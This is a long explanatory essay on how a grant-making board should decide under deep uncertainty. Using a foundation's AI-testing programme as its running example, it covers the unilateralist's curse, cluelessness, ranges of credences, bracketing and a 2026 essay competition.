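Where funders do judge independently, a refusal is valuable evidence. Suppose another funder, which judges such programmes correctly 80% of the time, has refused to fund the foundation's tests because it thinks they do harm. That should lower the board's probability that the tests help from 60% to 27%, as much as an unfavourable result from the year-long study would, and the board can find out with one phone call. The board needs to ask why the other funder refused, since it may only have run out of money.

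If talking doesn't settle the matter, funders can require stronger evidence before acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for a case where true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero and each funder's errors are as widely spread as the effects. A lone funder should act on any positive estimate. With two funders, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, at least one standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 20 units per $1 million, the thresholds for two and four funders are about 11 and 20 units.

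Funders could also decide by majority vote. If five funders each have a 20% chance of wrongly backing a harmful programme, the chance that a majority backs it is only 6%. Voting would also reject a few good programmes. If each funder has an 80% chance of backing a programme that helps, a majority will back it 94% of the time, whereas at least one of the five would almost always back it.

Scientists have sometimes managed to wait together. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines for restarting the work. Tying the pause to a meeting where scientists would decide what came next helped.

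A serious objection to this deference is that much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour their advice, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on that concession. One hard case is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful rebels better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good. Neither reply settles the historical question, but a funder can avoid most of it by asking whether the step is reversible. If it disagrees with its peers and pays for a small trial it can end, it will at worst waste some money and produce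 evidence for the others, whereas paying for something permanent would overrule them.

The unilateralist's curse also has a reverse form: when everyone has a veto, a single refusal can block a study. If the foundation's study needs records from five developers, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing, there is a 67% chance that at least one will refuse. The researchers should plan a study that can go ahead with records from only four.

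## Telling a question that study can answer from one it cannot

Waiting a year makes sense only if the study can reduce the doubt that is holding the board back. Developers' staff records can't show whether the tests will leave the world better off over the coming centuries, and philosophers disagree about whether any amount of research could. They mostly discuss malaria charities, but their arguments apply to anything whose effects spread far enough.

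### Simple and complex cluelessness

*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) describes someone who stops on the way home from work to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them get everywhere at slightly different times, and they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day. A few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born and has different descendants. The difference between the two children's lives is almost certainly larger than the benefit of helping the old lady cross safely.

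Greaves argues that the number of people whose identity an action changes is likely to grow with each generation, contrary to some philosophers' view that an action's effects fade with time. The good and bad effects also rarely cancel out as fully as other philosophers have supposed. If the crossing has 10,000 later effects, each as large as the crossing itself and equally likely to be good or bad, their net effect, good or bad, will on average be about 80 times as large as the crossing itself (0.8 × √10,000). So nobody can be much more than 50% sure that helping her will turn out better than walking past.

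This is *simple cluelessness*, and Greaves thinks it gives nobody a reason to walk past the old lady. For any story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past does. The two cancel out in an expected value calculation, leaving the foreseeable benefit of helping her.

The philosopher James Lenman had objected that this reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which requires equal credence in two possibilities when the evidence favours neither. That principle leads to contradictions if applied everywhere. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, you would have to be 50% sure it is red when the options are "red" and "not red", but only 10% sure when the options are ten colours. Greaves answers that some narrower version of the principle must be right, because doctors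 and scientists rely on one whenever they begin an analysis without favouring any result. A narrower version could apply to the two dictator stories because they match exactly, while excluding "red" and "not red", which don't.

*Complex cluelessness* arises when there are reasons to expect one option's unforeseen effects to be systematically better than another's, other reasons to expect them to be systematically worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves gives the example of a charity that distributes malaria nets. The nets save children, who may later have children of their own, but parents may have fewer children if they expect them to survive. If the population does grow, there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we cannot assume that they cancel out. Foreign funding for health care may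 also make governments less inclined to provide health care themselves.

The foundation's tests fit this description, since they might show governments how to regulate AI or give them an excuse not to. But Greaves points out that many ordinary decisions fit it too, such as whether to go to war, which degree to take, whether to have children and whether to give up caffeine. Most people make these decisions without feeling paralysed. She concludes that either people worry too much about cluelessness when they give to charity, or her three conditions miss what makes that cluelessness troubling.

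### Fragile credences

Two analysts each have a credence of 50% that the next developer to pass the tests will keep its own checks. The first has seen one of two developers keep its checks, and the second has seen 500 of 1,000 do so. If the next developer keeps its checks, a standard rule for learning from counts raises the first analyst's credence, which is fragile, to 60%, and the second's, which is resilient, to 50.05%.

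*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* uses this difference to explain the two kinds of cluelessness. Someone could think for a thousand years about which hand movements prevent hurricanes and learn nothing, so a credence about that is resilient, and it is sensible to act on the best guess without further study. Lewis expects that an hour, a week or a decade of thought would shift an estimate of whether economic growth in poor countries is good for the long-run future, though most of the uncertainty would remain.

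On this account, the questions most worth studying are those that leave us in complex cluelessness. It is much harder to learn how population growth affects technological progress than to count the deaths that bed nets prevent. But the effect on progress matters so much more that, by the formula for a study's value, even a poor study of it could be the better one to fund. Lewis suspects that people who try to do the most good have mistakenly measured the easy effects ever more precisely while guessing at the large ones.

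Lewis quotes the economist Philip Trammell on a condition for this advice. Pondering is worthwhile only if it will separate the better options from the worse ones soon enough to justify the value lost in the meantime. Otherwise one should choose immediately. Suppose the board loses one unit of value for each month it spends thinking about the tests' effect on future laws, and its guesses become better than chance only after two years. If it gives up after one year, it has lost 12 units and still chooses at random. Trammell thinks every hard question may have an initial period in which thinking doesn't improve the choice, lasting anywhere from thousandths of a second to thousands of years.

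Lewis thinks the record of forecasting suggests that the period is usually short. In December 2017 a forecasting site asked whether any EU country besides Britain would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. Lewis knew almost nothing about politics in the 27 countries and quickly answered 10%. None scheduled one. Forecasters measure their errors with the Brier score. In the version used here, a perfect forecast scores 0 and always answering 50% scores 0.5. Lewis's answer scored 0.02, and the median forecaster scored 0.019.

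One good guess proves little, but Lewis reports an average score of about 0.23 across many such questions, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same ones. Both are clearly better than a coin toss. Past frequencies don't explain all of this success, because forecasters also have to work through long chains of doubtful inferences, such as how far to trust an anonymous report that Donald Trump is unhappy with his chief of staff.

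### When the evidence supports a range

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) doubts that any single number can represent so much ignorance. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, a bed-net charity, with Make-A-Wish, which arranges treats for seriously ill children. An average wish costs about $7,500, while the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the malaria charity could save a young child's life for about $4,500. The malaria charity looks clearly better on these figures, but distant effects could change the comparison. Mogensen cites a calculation by Bostrom in which lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, a rise in the risk of one in ten quadrillion would outweigh a saved life, and nobody knows whether spending $4,500 on bed nets changes the risk by that much, or in which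 direction.

Mogensen therefore represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions, one for each reasonable way to weigh the evidence. Under the *maximality rule*, the person should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every distribution in the set. Suppose that, across the set, the malaria charity ranges from 2,000 lives worse than Make-A-Wish to 3,000 lives better. The rule then permits a gift to either charity. The two count as incomparable rather than equally good, since they are far apart on most of the distributions.

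Improving one option slightly shows whether two options are equal or incomparable. If two jobs are equally good, an extra $100 a year makes one better, but someone torn between becoming a lawyer and becoming a violinist will still be torn after the law firm adds $100. Philosophers call this *insensitivity to mild sweetening*. In the charity example, one more saved life changes the range from −2,000 to +3,000 into −1,999 to +3,001, which still extends far on both sides of zero. New evidence can also be a mild sweetening. If the board can't rank two options after reading fifty conflicting arguments about future laws, a fifty-first that slightly favours expanding needn't enable it to rank them.

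Mogensen expects the same result for efforts to warn people about the dangers of AI, because nobody has, or will soon have, good evidence that they achieve their ultimate aims. He admits that he can't prove the range has to be so wide and that his argument rests largely on intuition. He is even inclined to believe that the malaria charity is the better choice, but he lacks a theory of decisions that supports this conclusion without understating the uncertainty.

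### Possibilities nobody has pictured

Anthony DiGiovanni offers a reason for the range to be wide. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Resource guide*, summarises a series of essays on *unawareness*. Some of the possibilities that matter most have never occurred to anybody. People have thought of others only under a broad label, such as "governments respond badly", that covers futures too different from one another for anyone to put a value on it. The argument runs in three steps:

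1. To prefer one option because its total consequences are better, a person needs grounds to expect that an idealised version of themselves, who could add up all the consequences, would rate it higher.
2. Someone whose picture of the consequences is coarse enough has no grounds to expect a higher rating, a lower one or an equal one.
3. When the consequences include everything that will ever happen to anyone, everybody's picture is that coarse.

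It follows that no action has better support than any other when judged by the total good of the whole future. A little more evidence doesn't change this, because it is slight compared with all that is missing. The conclusion doesn't affect ordinary reasons for acting, such as a promise or a duty to one's children.

DiGiovanni illustrates the third step with research on keeping AI systems under human control. In a simplified version, the research makes an AI takeover 2 percentage points less likely and a future shaped by well-meaning people 1 point more likely, and the remaining point goes to futures worth nothing. DiGiovanni gives a takeover a value of 0.7 in this case, because AI systems might do something worthwhile with the future. If the well-meaning people's future is worth 2, the research does good (−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 = +0.006). If those people achieve much less and their future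 is worth only 0.2, the research does harm (−0.012). Many people in AI safety would value a takeover at zero or less, in which case the research does good in both cases. DiGiovanni still gets a negative total with such a value, but only by assuming that the research makes a takeover more likely or takes probability from other good futures.

According to DiGiovanni's summary of the argument, also titled *Cluelessness*, not knowing the direction of unknown effects doesn't imply that they cancel out the way they do for the old lady. Anyone who discovers a new way for a programme to backfire has learned something about what other effects might be missing, so the unknown effects are no longer symmetric. People may also notice some kinds of possible effects more easily than others.

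Robert Jones, posting on behalf of the AI model Claude, argued in a public question session, Tremlett and DiGiovanni's *AMA* (2026), that the unknown should count as balanced unless somebody has thought of a reason to treat it as lopsided. A person can then weigh that reason like any other. DiGiovanni agreed that there has to be a reason, but said that a general one is enough, without any example of a missing possibility. A follow-up question was how wide a range of distributions such reasons could justify. The whole argument depends on the answer, since one option might be ahead on every distribution in a narrow range.

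### Trouble with ranges

A range of estimates can be so wide that no evidence narrows it. Suppose someone knows nothing about how a coin is biased and allows every starting view. The coin then lands heads in 90 of 100 tosses. Starting as if they had already seen 1 head and 9,999 tails, they would now expect heads 0.9% of the time. Starting with the reverse, they would expect it 99.9% of the time. The set includes both views, so the range has hardly narrowed. This is called *belief inertia*, and Lewis fears that it would make ignorance about distant effects permanent. Several studies and a systematic review might all find that bed nets increase the population, but one distribution in the set that barely changes with evidence could still prevent any conclusion.

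Defenders can exclude distributions that evidence would barely change. In the question session, DiGiovanni advised setting credences as an ordinary forecaster would and, when the choice between several distributions seems arbitrary, including them all. That gives no reason to include a distribution that treats the coin as though somebody had already tossed it 10,000 times. The advice is sensible, but the verdict then depends on which distributions a person chooses to include, and the boundary is very blurry. Some philosophers now give the distributions in the set different weights, which would stop one outlier from blocking a verdict. *Ambiguity, coherence, and performance* examines this approach.

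Using a range of credences can also lead someone to turn down a guaranteed gain. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes two bets offered one after the other. The first wins $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But if a person's credence in the claim runs from 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so the maximality rule permits refusing both. Mogensen accepts this drawback but replies that the alternatives have worse ones. For instance, a rule that judges each option by its worst expected value demands extreme pessimism.

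In August 2026 an online forum announced the results of a competition, which drew 76 essays, for the best critique of DiGiovanni's argument. The winner, Elliott Thornley, objected that the maximality rule can permit an option that isn't best on any distribution (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). If one option is worth 10 on one distribution and 0 on another, a second is worth 0 on the first and 10 on the other, and a third is worth 4 on both, the rule allows the third, although tossing a coin between the first two is worth 5 on both. Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, found it implausible that a clear preference should vanish because a single distribution favours the other option, and proposed preferences that come in degrees. The three judges said that the essays had not significantly changed their minds, but this is weak evidence against the objections, since two of them were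 DiGiovanni and Mogensen.

### From next year to the next thousand years

The forecasting record is a reason to give numbers for questions that resolve within a year or two, but a much weaker reason to give them for questions about the distant future. Lewis's forecasters could see how earlier questions had turned out, and elections and resignations happen often enough to compare. Nobody has seen how a question about the next thousand years turned out. Lewis acknowledges this but thinks the two kinds of question differ only in degree.

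How much a forecast beats chance may be what matters. The foundation's tests change what developers do, which changes which models they release, which changes what governments do, and so on. If a person judges the direction of each step correctly 80% of the time and the errors are independent, they get the overall direction right only 54% of the time after five steps and 50.3% after ten. Lewis can say that 50.3% is still better than chance, which is enough for someone who must choose today at no cost, but it is far too little to justify paying for a study. In the question session, DiGiovanni went further and doubted that good calibration over a few years justifies any confidence about the balance of far-future effects, even if AI makes near-term forecasts much better.

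Ben West, a participant, asked DiGiovanni whether the obstacle to an answer is that nobody has developed the right theory of how movements shape new technology, that nobody could check such a theory because nobody observes the value of the far future, or that the decisive facts are out of reach of any theory. DiGiovanni mostly blamed the missing theory but was open to the other two explanations. DiGiovanni also thought the theory would have to cover so much that developing it might never be feasible, even for very advanced AI.

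That position is more modest than it first appears, because if the obstacle is a theory that doesn't exist yet, the ignorance is not permanent. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) argues against treating a hard question as one that even careful investigation can't advance, and says it is much too early to close off inquiry. But a funder who must decide this year can't use a theory that might arrive in 2060, so their choice about a one-year study should be the same whether somebody may answer the question one day or nobody ever can.

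### Have AI safety efforts reversed direction?

If unimagined possibilities often overturn people's conclusions, there should be examples. In July 2026 West asked DiGiovanni for the clearest case in which people were confident that something helped, then learned of a new consideration and became confident that it harmed. West ruled out stories like that of Johann Kühberger, who is said to have saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning. Those are cases of simple cluelessness, because a rescuer has no more reason to expect the child to do great harm than great good.

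DiGiovanni's best example came from animal welfare. People who give up beef may eat more chicken or fish, and it takes many more of these smaller animals for the same amount of meat. Some campaigners who had thought reducing beef consumption was clearly good came to think it was clearly bad. For AI, DiGiovanni pointed to early efforts to warn people about artificial general intelligence. These efforts seemed clearly good until it appeared that they had encouraged some people to build it.

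West wasn't persuaded. Bostrom had named the danger of drawing attention to a harmful idea in 2011, and at a 2015 conference someone told West that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which gave some of the earliest warnings, was doing net harm for this reason. West thought the people involved knew about the risk but misjudged its size. West also recalled that people in these circles once talked constantly about crucial considerations and now mostly refine arguments they already had in 2016. DiGiovanni replied that people knew about the risk in outline but still gave it too little weight, because they hadn't pictured in any detail how it would happen.

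DiGiovanni and West largely agree about what happened but disagree about what to call it. If every underestimated risk counts as a failure to picture it in detail, almost any mistake would seem to support DiGiovanni. West's evidence is limited too, because it is one person's memories of what others were saying years ago. The exchange is still useful to a funder, because if the early advocates misjudged a risk they could name, someone might have been able to study it, for example by asking founders of AI companies what had inspired them.

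Another participant thought that movements this young are the wrong place to look, and offered the example of alchemists who discovered gunpowder while seeking eternal life. They could hardly have imagined modern war. West agreed that a shortage of recent examples doesn't rule out future ones. The cases give a funder little reason to expect an unimagined reversal within the next few years, but they are much less reassuring about the next few centuries.

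### Three states that look alike

A board member who says "it could go either way" may have a fragile credence, a resilient one, or no single credence. The table shows how the three differ.

| State | Example | Effect of a little new evidence | Is research worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | Whether developers drop their own checks | Moves the credence noticeably | Yes, if it arrives in time and could change the choice |
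| Resilient | Whether holding a board meeting five minutes later leads to a worse government in 2150 | Almost none | No |
| Indeterminate | Whether the tests improve the whole future, if Mogensen or DiGiovanni is right | Shifts the range but leaves zero inside it | Only if it could move or narrow the range enough to rank the options |

A credence is resilient if further study wouldn't change it, and it needn't be near 50%. Someone who knows a die is fair, for example, gives a four a one in six chance, and more rolls won't change that. A person with a resilient credence can act on it without waiting for more study.

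Research can be worthwhile even in the indeterminate state. Suppose the board's reasonable estimates of the tests' effect run from −40 to +60 units per $1 million, each with a standard deviation of 88. Under the maximality rule, the board can't rank expanding against keeping the money. It could instead pay 2 units for a study with an error of 88 and expand unless the result is below −28. Before subtracting the study's cost, this plan is worth 64.9 units on the most optimistic estimate, compared with 60 for expanding now, and 6.2 units on the most pessimistic, compared with zero for keeping the money. It also beats both options on every estimate in between, so the board can rank it first.

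That result depends on how much the delay loses and how precise the study is. If the delay loses more than about 4.5% of the programme's value, expanding now is better on the most optimistic estimate, and the board again can't rank its options. If the study's error is 880 instead of 88, the study is worth its cost only on estimates that are already close to zero. The board then can't tell whether to run the study, for the same reason it can't tell whether to expand.

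### Questions that help to tell them apart

The most useful question the board can ask is what observation would change the answer from help to harm. For the staff records, it is a cut of more than 71% in the time developers spend on their own checks. If no one on the board can describe such an observation, or if it would come thirty years after the decision, a study cannot help the board decide. The board can sometimes make part of the question answerable by narrowing it. For example, a researcher cannot observe whether tests improve AI law in general, but can count the draft bills that accept a passed test in place of a developer's own checks.

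The board should also ask whether earlier research has changed the estimate. One trial reversed medical opinion about the heart drugs. The evidence on bed nets and population is more mixed. Mogensen lists some studies in which births fall enough to offset the children saved and others in which they don't. These studies use different methods and are hard to combine, but they at least measure the effect in dispute, so a better one might change the estimate. Muehlhauser's hundreds of hours of discussion about AI governance, by contrast, produced little agreement even about whether faster progress would be safer. Discussion is a weak way to study anything, so this doesn't prove the question is hopeless, but it does suggest that another hundred hours of discussion wouldn't be worthwhile.

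New considerations may also keep reversing the conclusion, as they do on Bostrom's deliberation ladder. Their size matters more than their number. Suppose four successive arguments move an estimate by +40, −20, +10 and −5 units. Each opposes the last, but the estimate stays positive and is settling near 27. If they instead move it by +40, −50, +60 and −70, each argument after the first changes its sign, and a fifth could move it by any amount in either direction. Lewis concedes that a question might have an endless ladder of this second kind, and says it should then be treated much like simple cluelessness.

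A board that expects the next argument to lower its estimate should lower the estimate now. Karnofsky expected further reflection to push his odds closer to even, which in effect gave him a reason to call them even already. The board can keep a dated record of its estimate and each argument that changed it, which would show whether the changes are getting smaller. A written record is more reliable than memory because people forget how sure they used to be.

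Lewis suggests a quicker check, which is to ask whether the answer depends on trivial details, such as the minute when somebody clicks a button. If it does, the uncertainty is of the simple kind and no study will reduce it. A second quick check is to imagine a small improvement. If a 1% cut in the testers' price would persuade the board to expand, the board regards the options as nearly equal. If the cut would make no difference, even though the board prefers neither option, the board may be unable to compare them, and a study that offers only slightly better evidence will probably not change that.

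For the foundation, the answers vary from one part of the programme to another.

| Question about the tests | What could change the answer | When | Likely state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do developers drop their own checks? | Staff records | Within a year | Fragile |
| Do legislators treat a pass as enough? | Wording of draft bills | One to three years | Fragile |
| Do the tests lead to better laws over 30 years? | The laws and their results | After the decision | Fragile in principle, but not in time |
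| Do the tests improve the whole future? | Nothing anyone can observe | Never | Fragile for Lewis, indeterminate for Mogensen and DiGiovanni |

The board should trust the last row least, because philosophers who have read the same arguments put it in different states. The board can still fund the study that the first row calls for.

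## Choosing when no study can settle the sign

Suppose the year-long study finds that developers keep up their own checks after a pass, and that each $1 million spent on the tests does about 20 units of good over the next few years. One board member still won't vote to expand, because she thinks the tests will matter mostly through the laws they inspire and the kind of AI those laws allow. She has read equally good arguments that this remote effect is large and helpful and that it is large and harmful. The board's reasonable estimates of it run from −90 to +90 units per $1 million, so the total runs from −70 to +110. No research the board could buy would narrow the range before the vote.

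The board has to decide what to do with the $20 million. One option is to leave it in the bank, which again counts as zero. People who have thought hard about this problem give very different advice.

### Acting on the best guess

The board could use a single estimate of the remote effect. If its staff guess +10 units, the total is +30 and the board expands. Lewis, who thinks even a poor guess can beat a coin toss, would be comfortable with this. Using one set of numbers for every grant also keeps the board consistent, so it won't turn down a guaranteed gain, as a funder with a range of credences might. But a board member might guess −30, which makes the total −10, and neither the member nor the staff could point to a mistake the other had made.

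A rule of thumb with a good record might help them agree. The essayist Brian Tomasik imagined someone in 1800 who wanted to do as much good as possible. That person could have guessed that peace, philosophical reflection, cooperative institutions and wisdom were worth promoting, and they may still be today. But Greaves and another philosopher, William MacAskill, suggest that someone in the Middle Ages with the same aim might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and missed the value of science.

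DiGiovanni doubts that even Tomasik's example proves much. It covers only two centuries, when human biology and human economies determined most of the results. The record also looks worse to anyone who counts the animals on factory farms, which a stable civilisation made possible. The verdict depends on the goal too, since someone who wanted to save immortal souls would judge modern philosophy a disaster.

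Another rule is to trust short arguments over long ones. The argument that tests find dangers has one step. The argument that passing a test leads to a weak law, then a careless industry, then a catastrophe has several, and any of them could fail. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, a four-step story has a 41% chance of coming true. DiGiovanni replies that there may be a great many such stories. If there were 50, about 20 would come true, and the board has probably thought of only a few.

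Giving a small credence to the best guess hardly helps the board decide whether to expand, because the sceptical view allows such a wide range of values. With a 10% credence in the best guess of +30 and a 90% credence in the sceptical view, on which the value could be anything from −70 to +110, the expected value of expanding could be anything from −60 to +102. Some people argue that if no option is better than any other, the board loses nothing by acting as though its guess meant something. That would work if the sceptical view put the value of expanding at zero, because the same credences would then make expanding worth 3 units.

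### Choosing on other grounds

DiGiovanni would have the board stop trying to rank its options by their total consequences. It could turn to values that don't depend on them, such as integrity, care for loved ones and "generally not being a jerk". Some of these apply to the foundation. If it has promised the testers three years of funding, it should pay, and it shouldn't let a developer advertise a pass as proof of safety. But neither duty determines whether it should expand.

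In an online discussion in August 2026, participants tried to find two actions whose consequences DiGiovanni would agree to rank. One participant proposed a choice between killing the 100 people most likely to work out how to compare actions and giving them $10 million. DiGiovanni agreed that giving the money is the right choice, but not because its total consequences are better. DiGiovanni accepted a ranking of consequences only in a very artificial case. Someone trapped with a puppy in a box that will certainly implode in ten seconds can know that not kicking the puppy has better consequences.

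Ordinary morality is a good guide to the murder case because it forbids murder whatever the consequences, but it is a poor guide to most grants. DiGiovanni's example is a choice between trying to prevent AI misalignment and studying a branch of philosophy that is irrelevant to helping anyone. The work on AI looks clearly preferable only if its consequences are better. A funder who accepts DiGiovanni's argument therefore loses the main reason for having an AI safety budget. DiGiovanni calls the conclusion sobering and admits to not knowing what should replace the usual approach. The conclusion may be true, but it would leave the board with very little guidance on how to spend its $20 million.

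DiGiovanni has since proposed a more systematic version, in which a person sets aside the moral views that can't compare two options and follows the largest group of views that can. This rules out obviously terrible acts. In closer cases, the answer may depend on how they count moral views, since "care about people alive today" could be one view or several.

### Setting aside the effects nobody can judge

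Many people feel that a clear benefit should decide the matter when everything else is in doubt. The researcher Jesse Clifton and colleagues have turned that feeling into a theory of choice, which they call *bracketing*. In the version they prefer, a person choosing between two options would:

1. List everyone the choice might affect.
2. Find the groups for which one option has the higher expected total on every reasonable probability distribution.
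3. Keep only the groups that can't grow any further, because adding anybody else would make the comparison unclear.
4. Choose the option that is better for all the remaining groups. If the groups disagree, the theory gives no verdict.

In the foundation's case, the people whom the tests protect over the next few years gain 20 units under every distribution. If the board also counts everyone who will live under later laws, the total ranges from −70 to +110, depending on the distribution. The board therefore brackets out those later people and expands.

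Clifton claims that doubt about some people's interests can't override the reason that other people's interests clearly provide. Bracketing therefore doesn't involve assuming that the remote effects cancel out. If the theory is right, it supports work with near-term benefits, such as malaria nets. It would also make the study of developers' checks far more important, because the effects that the study can measure would decide the vote.

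Finding another affected group can leave the board without a verdict. Suppose the expansion would also hurt people in a country whose weak regulator accepts a pass on the tests in place of its own checks, and that reasonable estimates of their loss run from 5 to 60 units. If the board adds them to the near-term beneficiaries, the total runs from −40 to +15. Because that total could be positive or negative, the board can't merge the two groups. Their interests favor opposite choices, so bracketing gives no answer. Clifton describes a similar conflict over campaigns against eating meat, which spare farmed animals but may increase the number of wild animals with bad lives.

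DiGiovanni objects that people can also divide the effects themselves in different ways. A donor to a malaria charity might be sure that the gift saves lives and clueless about its other effects. The same donor might also be sure that the gift makes some enormous, happy future slightly less likely, and clueless about everything else. Without a reason to prefer one division, the donor can conclude either that the gift helps or that it harms.

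Clifton and colleagues try to prevent this by fixing the units in advance, but neither of the main candidates is satisfactory. People matter morally, but almost any action changes which people will exist, so each option may be better for huge numbers of possible people. Clifton is also open to using regions of space and time, which are more likely to yield a verdict, even though hardly anyone thinks a region matters in itself.

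Bracketing can also rank three options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Clifton and colleagues argue that this is tolerable. They don't yet have a satisfactory account of decisions made over time, which is a more awkward problem for a funder. They can't say when a board should pay for a study that might change which effects it sets aside.

### Leaving the choice to better-informed successors

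The board could also postpone the choice and turn to *capacity-building*, which means gathering knowledge, money or influence for later use instead of intervening directly now. Greaves and MacAskill, Bostrom and Tomasik have all suggested some version of this, arguing that people in the future will know about possibilities nobody has thought of yet. Open Philanthropy's early spending on research and training in AI governance followed the same idea.

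For the foundation, this might mean investing most of the $20 million, training more testers, and paying for research. DiGiovanni separates such plans by their footprint, meaning how much they disturb the rest of the world. Building a movement or gaining influence over AI companies has a high footprint, so it carries many of the risks of direct work, as the early warnings about AI did.

Giving governments more options has a high footprint as well. In the interview excerpted in *Quotes*, Karnofsky called option value "kind of a bad concept" in policy. A company that doesn't know what to do can sensibly keep its options open, but a funder who helps a government gain new powers doesn't know who will hold them later or what those people will want. If the foundation helped set up a national testing office with the power to block releases, a later government could use it to protect a favoured company.

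DiGiovanni thinks the total effects of saving money and doing quiet research are just as unclear, even though both look much safer. If the foundation saves, other funders may copy it and pass up an urgent project that would have done a lot of good. If its staff spend a year thinking about how programmes backfire, they may come to favour a worse plan than they would otherwise have chosen.

Research can also work as intended without being clearly better than no research. Suppose that without research, the foundation will one day back a risky project worth between −50 and +100 units, and that with research, it will find a safe project worth between +5 and +20. The safe project does good on every estimate. But on the most optimistic estimate of the risky project, the research leaves the world at least 80 units worse off, so the board can't say that research is better on every estimate.

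Someone who can't tell whether humanity's long-run survival is good on balance can also hardly be sure that it is good to leave humanity's descendants richer and wiser.

Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) defends saving and research against these objections. Discoveries that a seemingly good plan was bad have mostly concerned particular large-scale interventions, and much less often the plan of learning more and keeping resources flexible. Vinding also answers DiGiovanni's warning that people's aims may change. Long-term studies find that adults' core values are fairly stable, and that concern for others tends to increase with age. A foundation has less reason for confidence on that point, because its board members change. DiGiovanni replied that the specific risks were only illustrations, and that the main objection is that any plan has large side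 effects which people understand too coarsely to add up.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered a similar doubt about his field with an analogy to a board game. Two equally skilled teams each get the rulebook an hour before play. One studies it and plans, while the other throws it away and watches television. The planners get no feedback and may talk themselves into a strategy that backfires, but Byrnes would still bet on them. He likewise thinks it is clearly better for somebody to work out what happens if a cosmic ray flips a bit in an AI system's computer than for nobody to do so.

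The person Byrnes was debating replied that private research is mostly harmless but not necessarily good, and that publishing it might draw attention away from more important risks. By the end they disagreed mainly about how much technical safety work does good on some reasonable views and no harm on the rest. Byrnes thought most of it does, and the other person thought very little does. Byrnes would not have been surprised to find mixed effects much more often in governance work, which is a concern for the foundation because its tests work partly through laws.

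The board game is a fair comparison for a goal such as preventing accidents over the next ten years. It is a weaker comparison for the good of the whole future, because in the game the teams know what counts as winning, studying the rules changes nothing outside the room, and somebody has written the rulebook.

### Whether learning can be a mistake

Kirdan, a participant in the August discussion, found it hard to believe that anyone could be clueless about whether even learning helps. Learning helps with almost every other goal, and Kirdan saw no reason it would stop helping when the goal is everyone's welfare. Kirdan asked whether an AI that cared only about making paperclips would also have no reason to learn anything.

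Kirdan admitted that the matter was less obvious than it had first seemed, partly because of *dilation*, in which new information widens a range of credences. Suppose the board is 50% sure that a fair coin landed heads, and its credence that the tests improve the whole future runs from 10% to 90%. Someone who knows both facts tells the board that either the coin landed heads and the tests help, or it landed tails and they don't. The board's credence in heads now also runs from 10% to 90%, so learning something true has made it less sure about the coin. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a single credence for each claim.

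Dilation shows that someone with a range of credences can be worse placed to decide after learning something, but not that this usually happens. The coin example needs an informant who reports that two facts match without revealing either, whereas a study that counts the hours developers spend on their own checks reports those hours directly.

The dispute matters little for the study of those checks, because the board wants to know what a few companies will do within a year. It matters much more for research into whether AI safety work improves the whole future. If Vinding is right, such research may be among the best things to fund. If DiGiovanni is right, its total consequences give the board neither more nor less reason to fund it than to do anything else. DiGiovanni's argument is therefore not a case against the research.

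A sensible board could pay for some research on the question from a small, separate budget with a fixed end date. Hiring a few existing researchers would be a smaller commitment than founding an institute, where jobs would depend on the question staying open. But the board should not postpone this year's vote in the hope of an answer.

### The 2026 essay competition

The competition for the best critique of DiGiovanni's argument opened in June 2026 on the EA Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists the selected essays, which forum users discussed from 17 to 23 August. The organisers paid $2,500 for the best of the 76 essays and $1,500 for each of the two that tied for second place. The judges, DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Clifton, withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because they were largely unpersuaded.

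The winner, Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026), builds on the point that a coin toss between two gambles can beat a safe option on every distribution, even when neither gamble does so alone. Under mild assumptions, if an option isn't best on any distribution, some lottery over the available options beats it on all of them. A clueless person should therefore avoid such options, and may choose any option that is the single best on at least one distribution. The easiest way to find one is to assign best-guess probabilities and choose whatever does best on them, so following Thornley's rule is almost the same as acting on the best guess. Thornley later granted that "almost" was too strong, because a clueless person could use different probabilities for each decision.

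Ruling options out is also harder than Thornley first thought. The essay's example is a $5 donation to Make-A-Wish. Nobody could work out by reasoning alone that $5 is better than both $4.99 and $5.01, so Thornley concluded that $5 is never the best amount. A reader pointed out that an option can fail to be better than another without being worse, and Thornley conceded that the test doesn't work.

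A half-sized expansion illustrates the problem. If benefits grow in proportion to spending, $10 million does half as much as $20 million on every distribution. Tossing a coin between $20 million and nothing is then worth the same as spending $10 million, so the coin toss is no better than the compromise. But the compromise is never the single best option either, and Thornley's rule leaves open whether the board may choose it.

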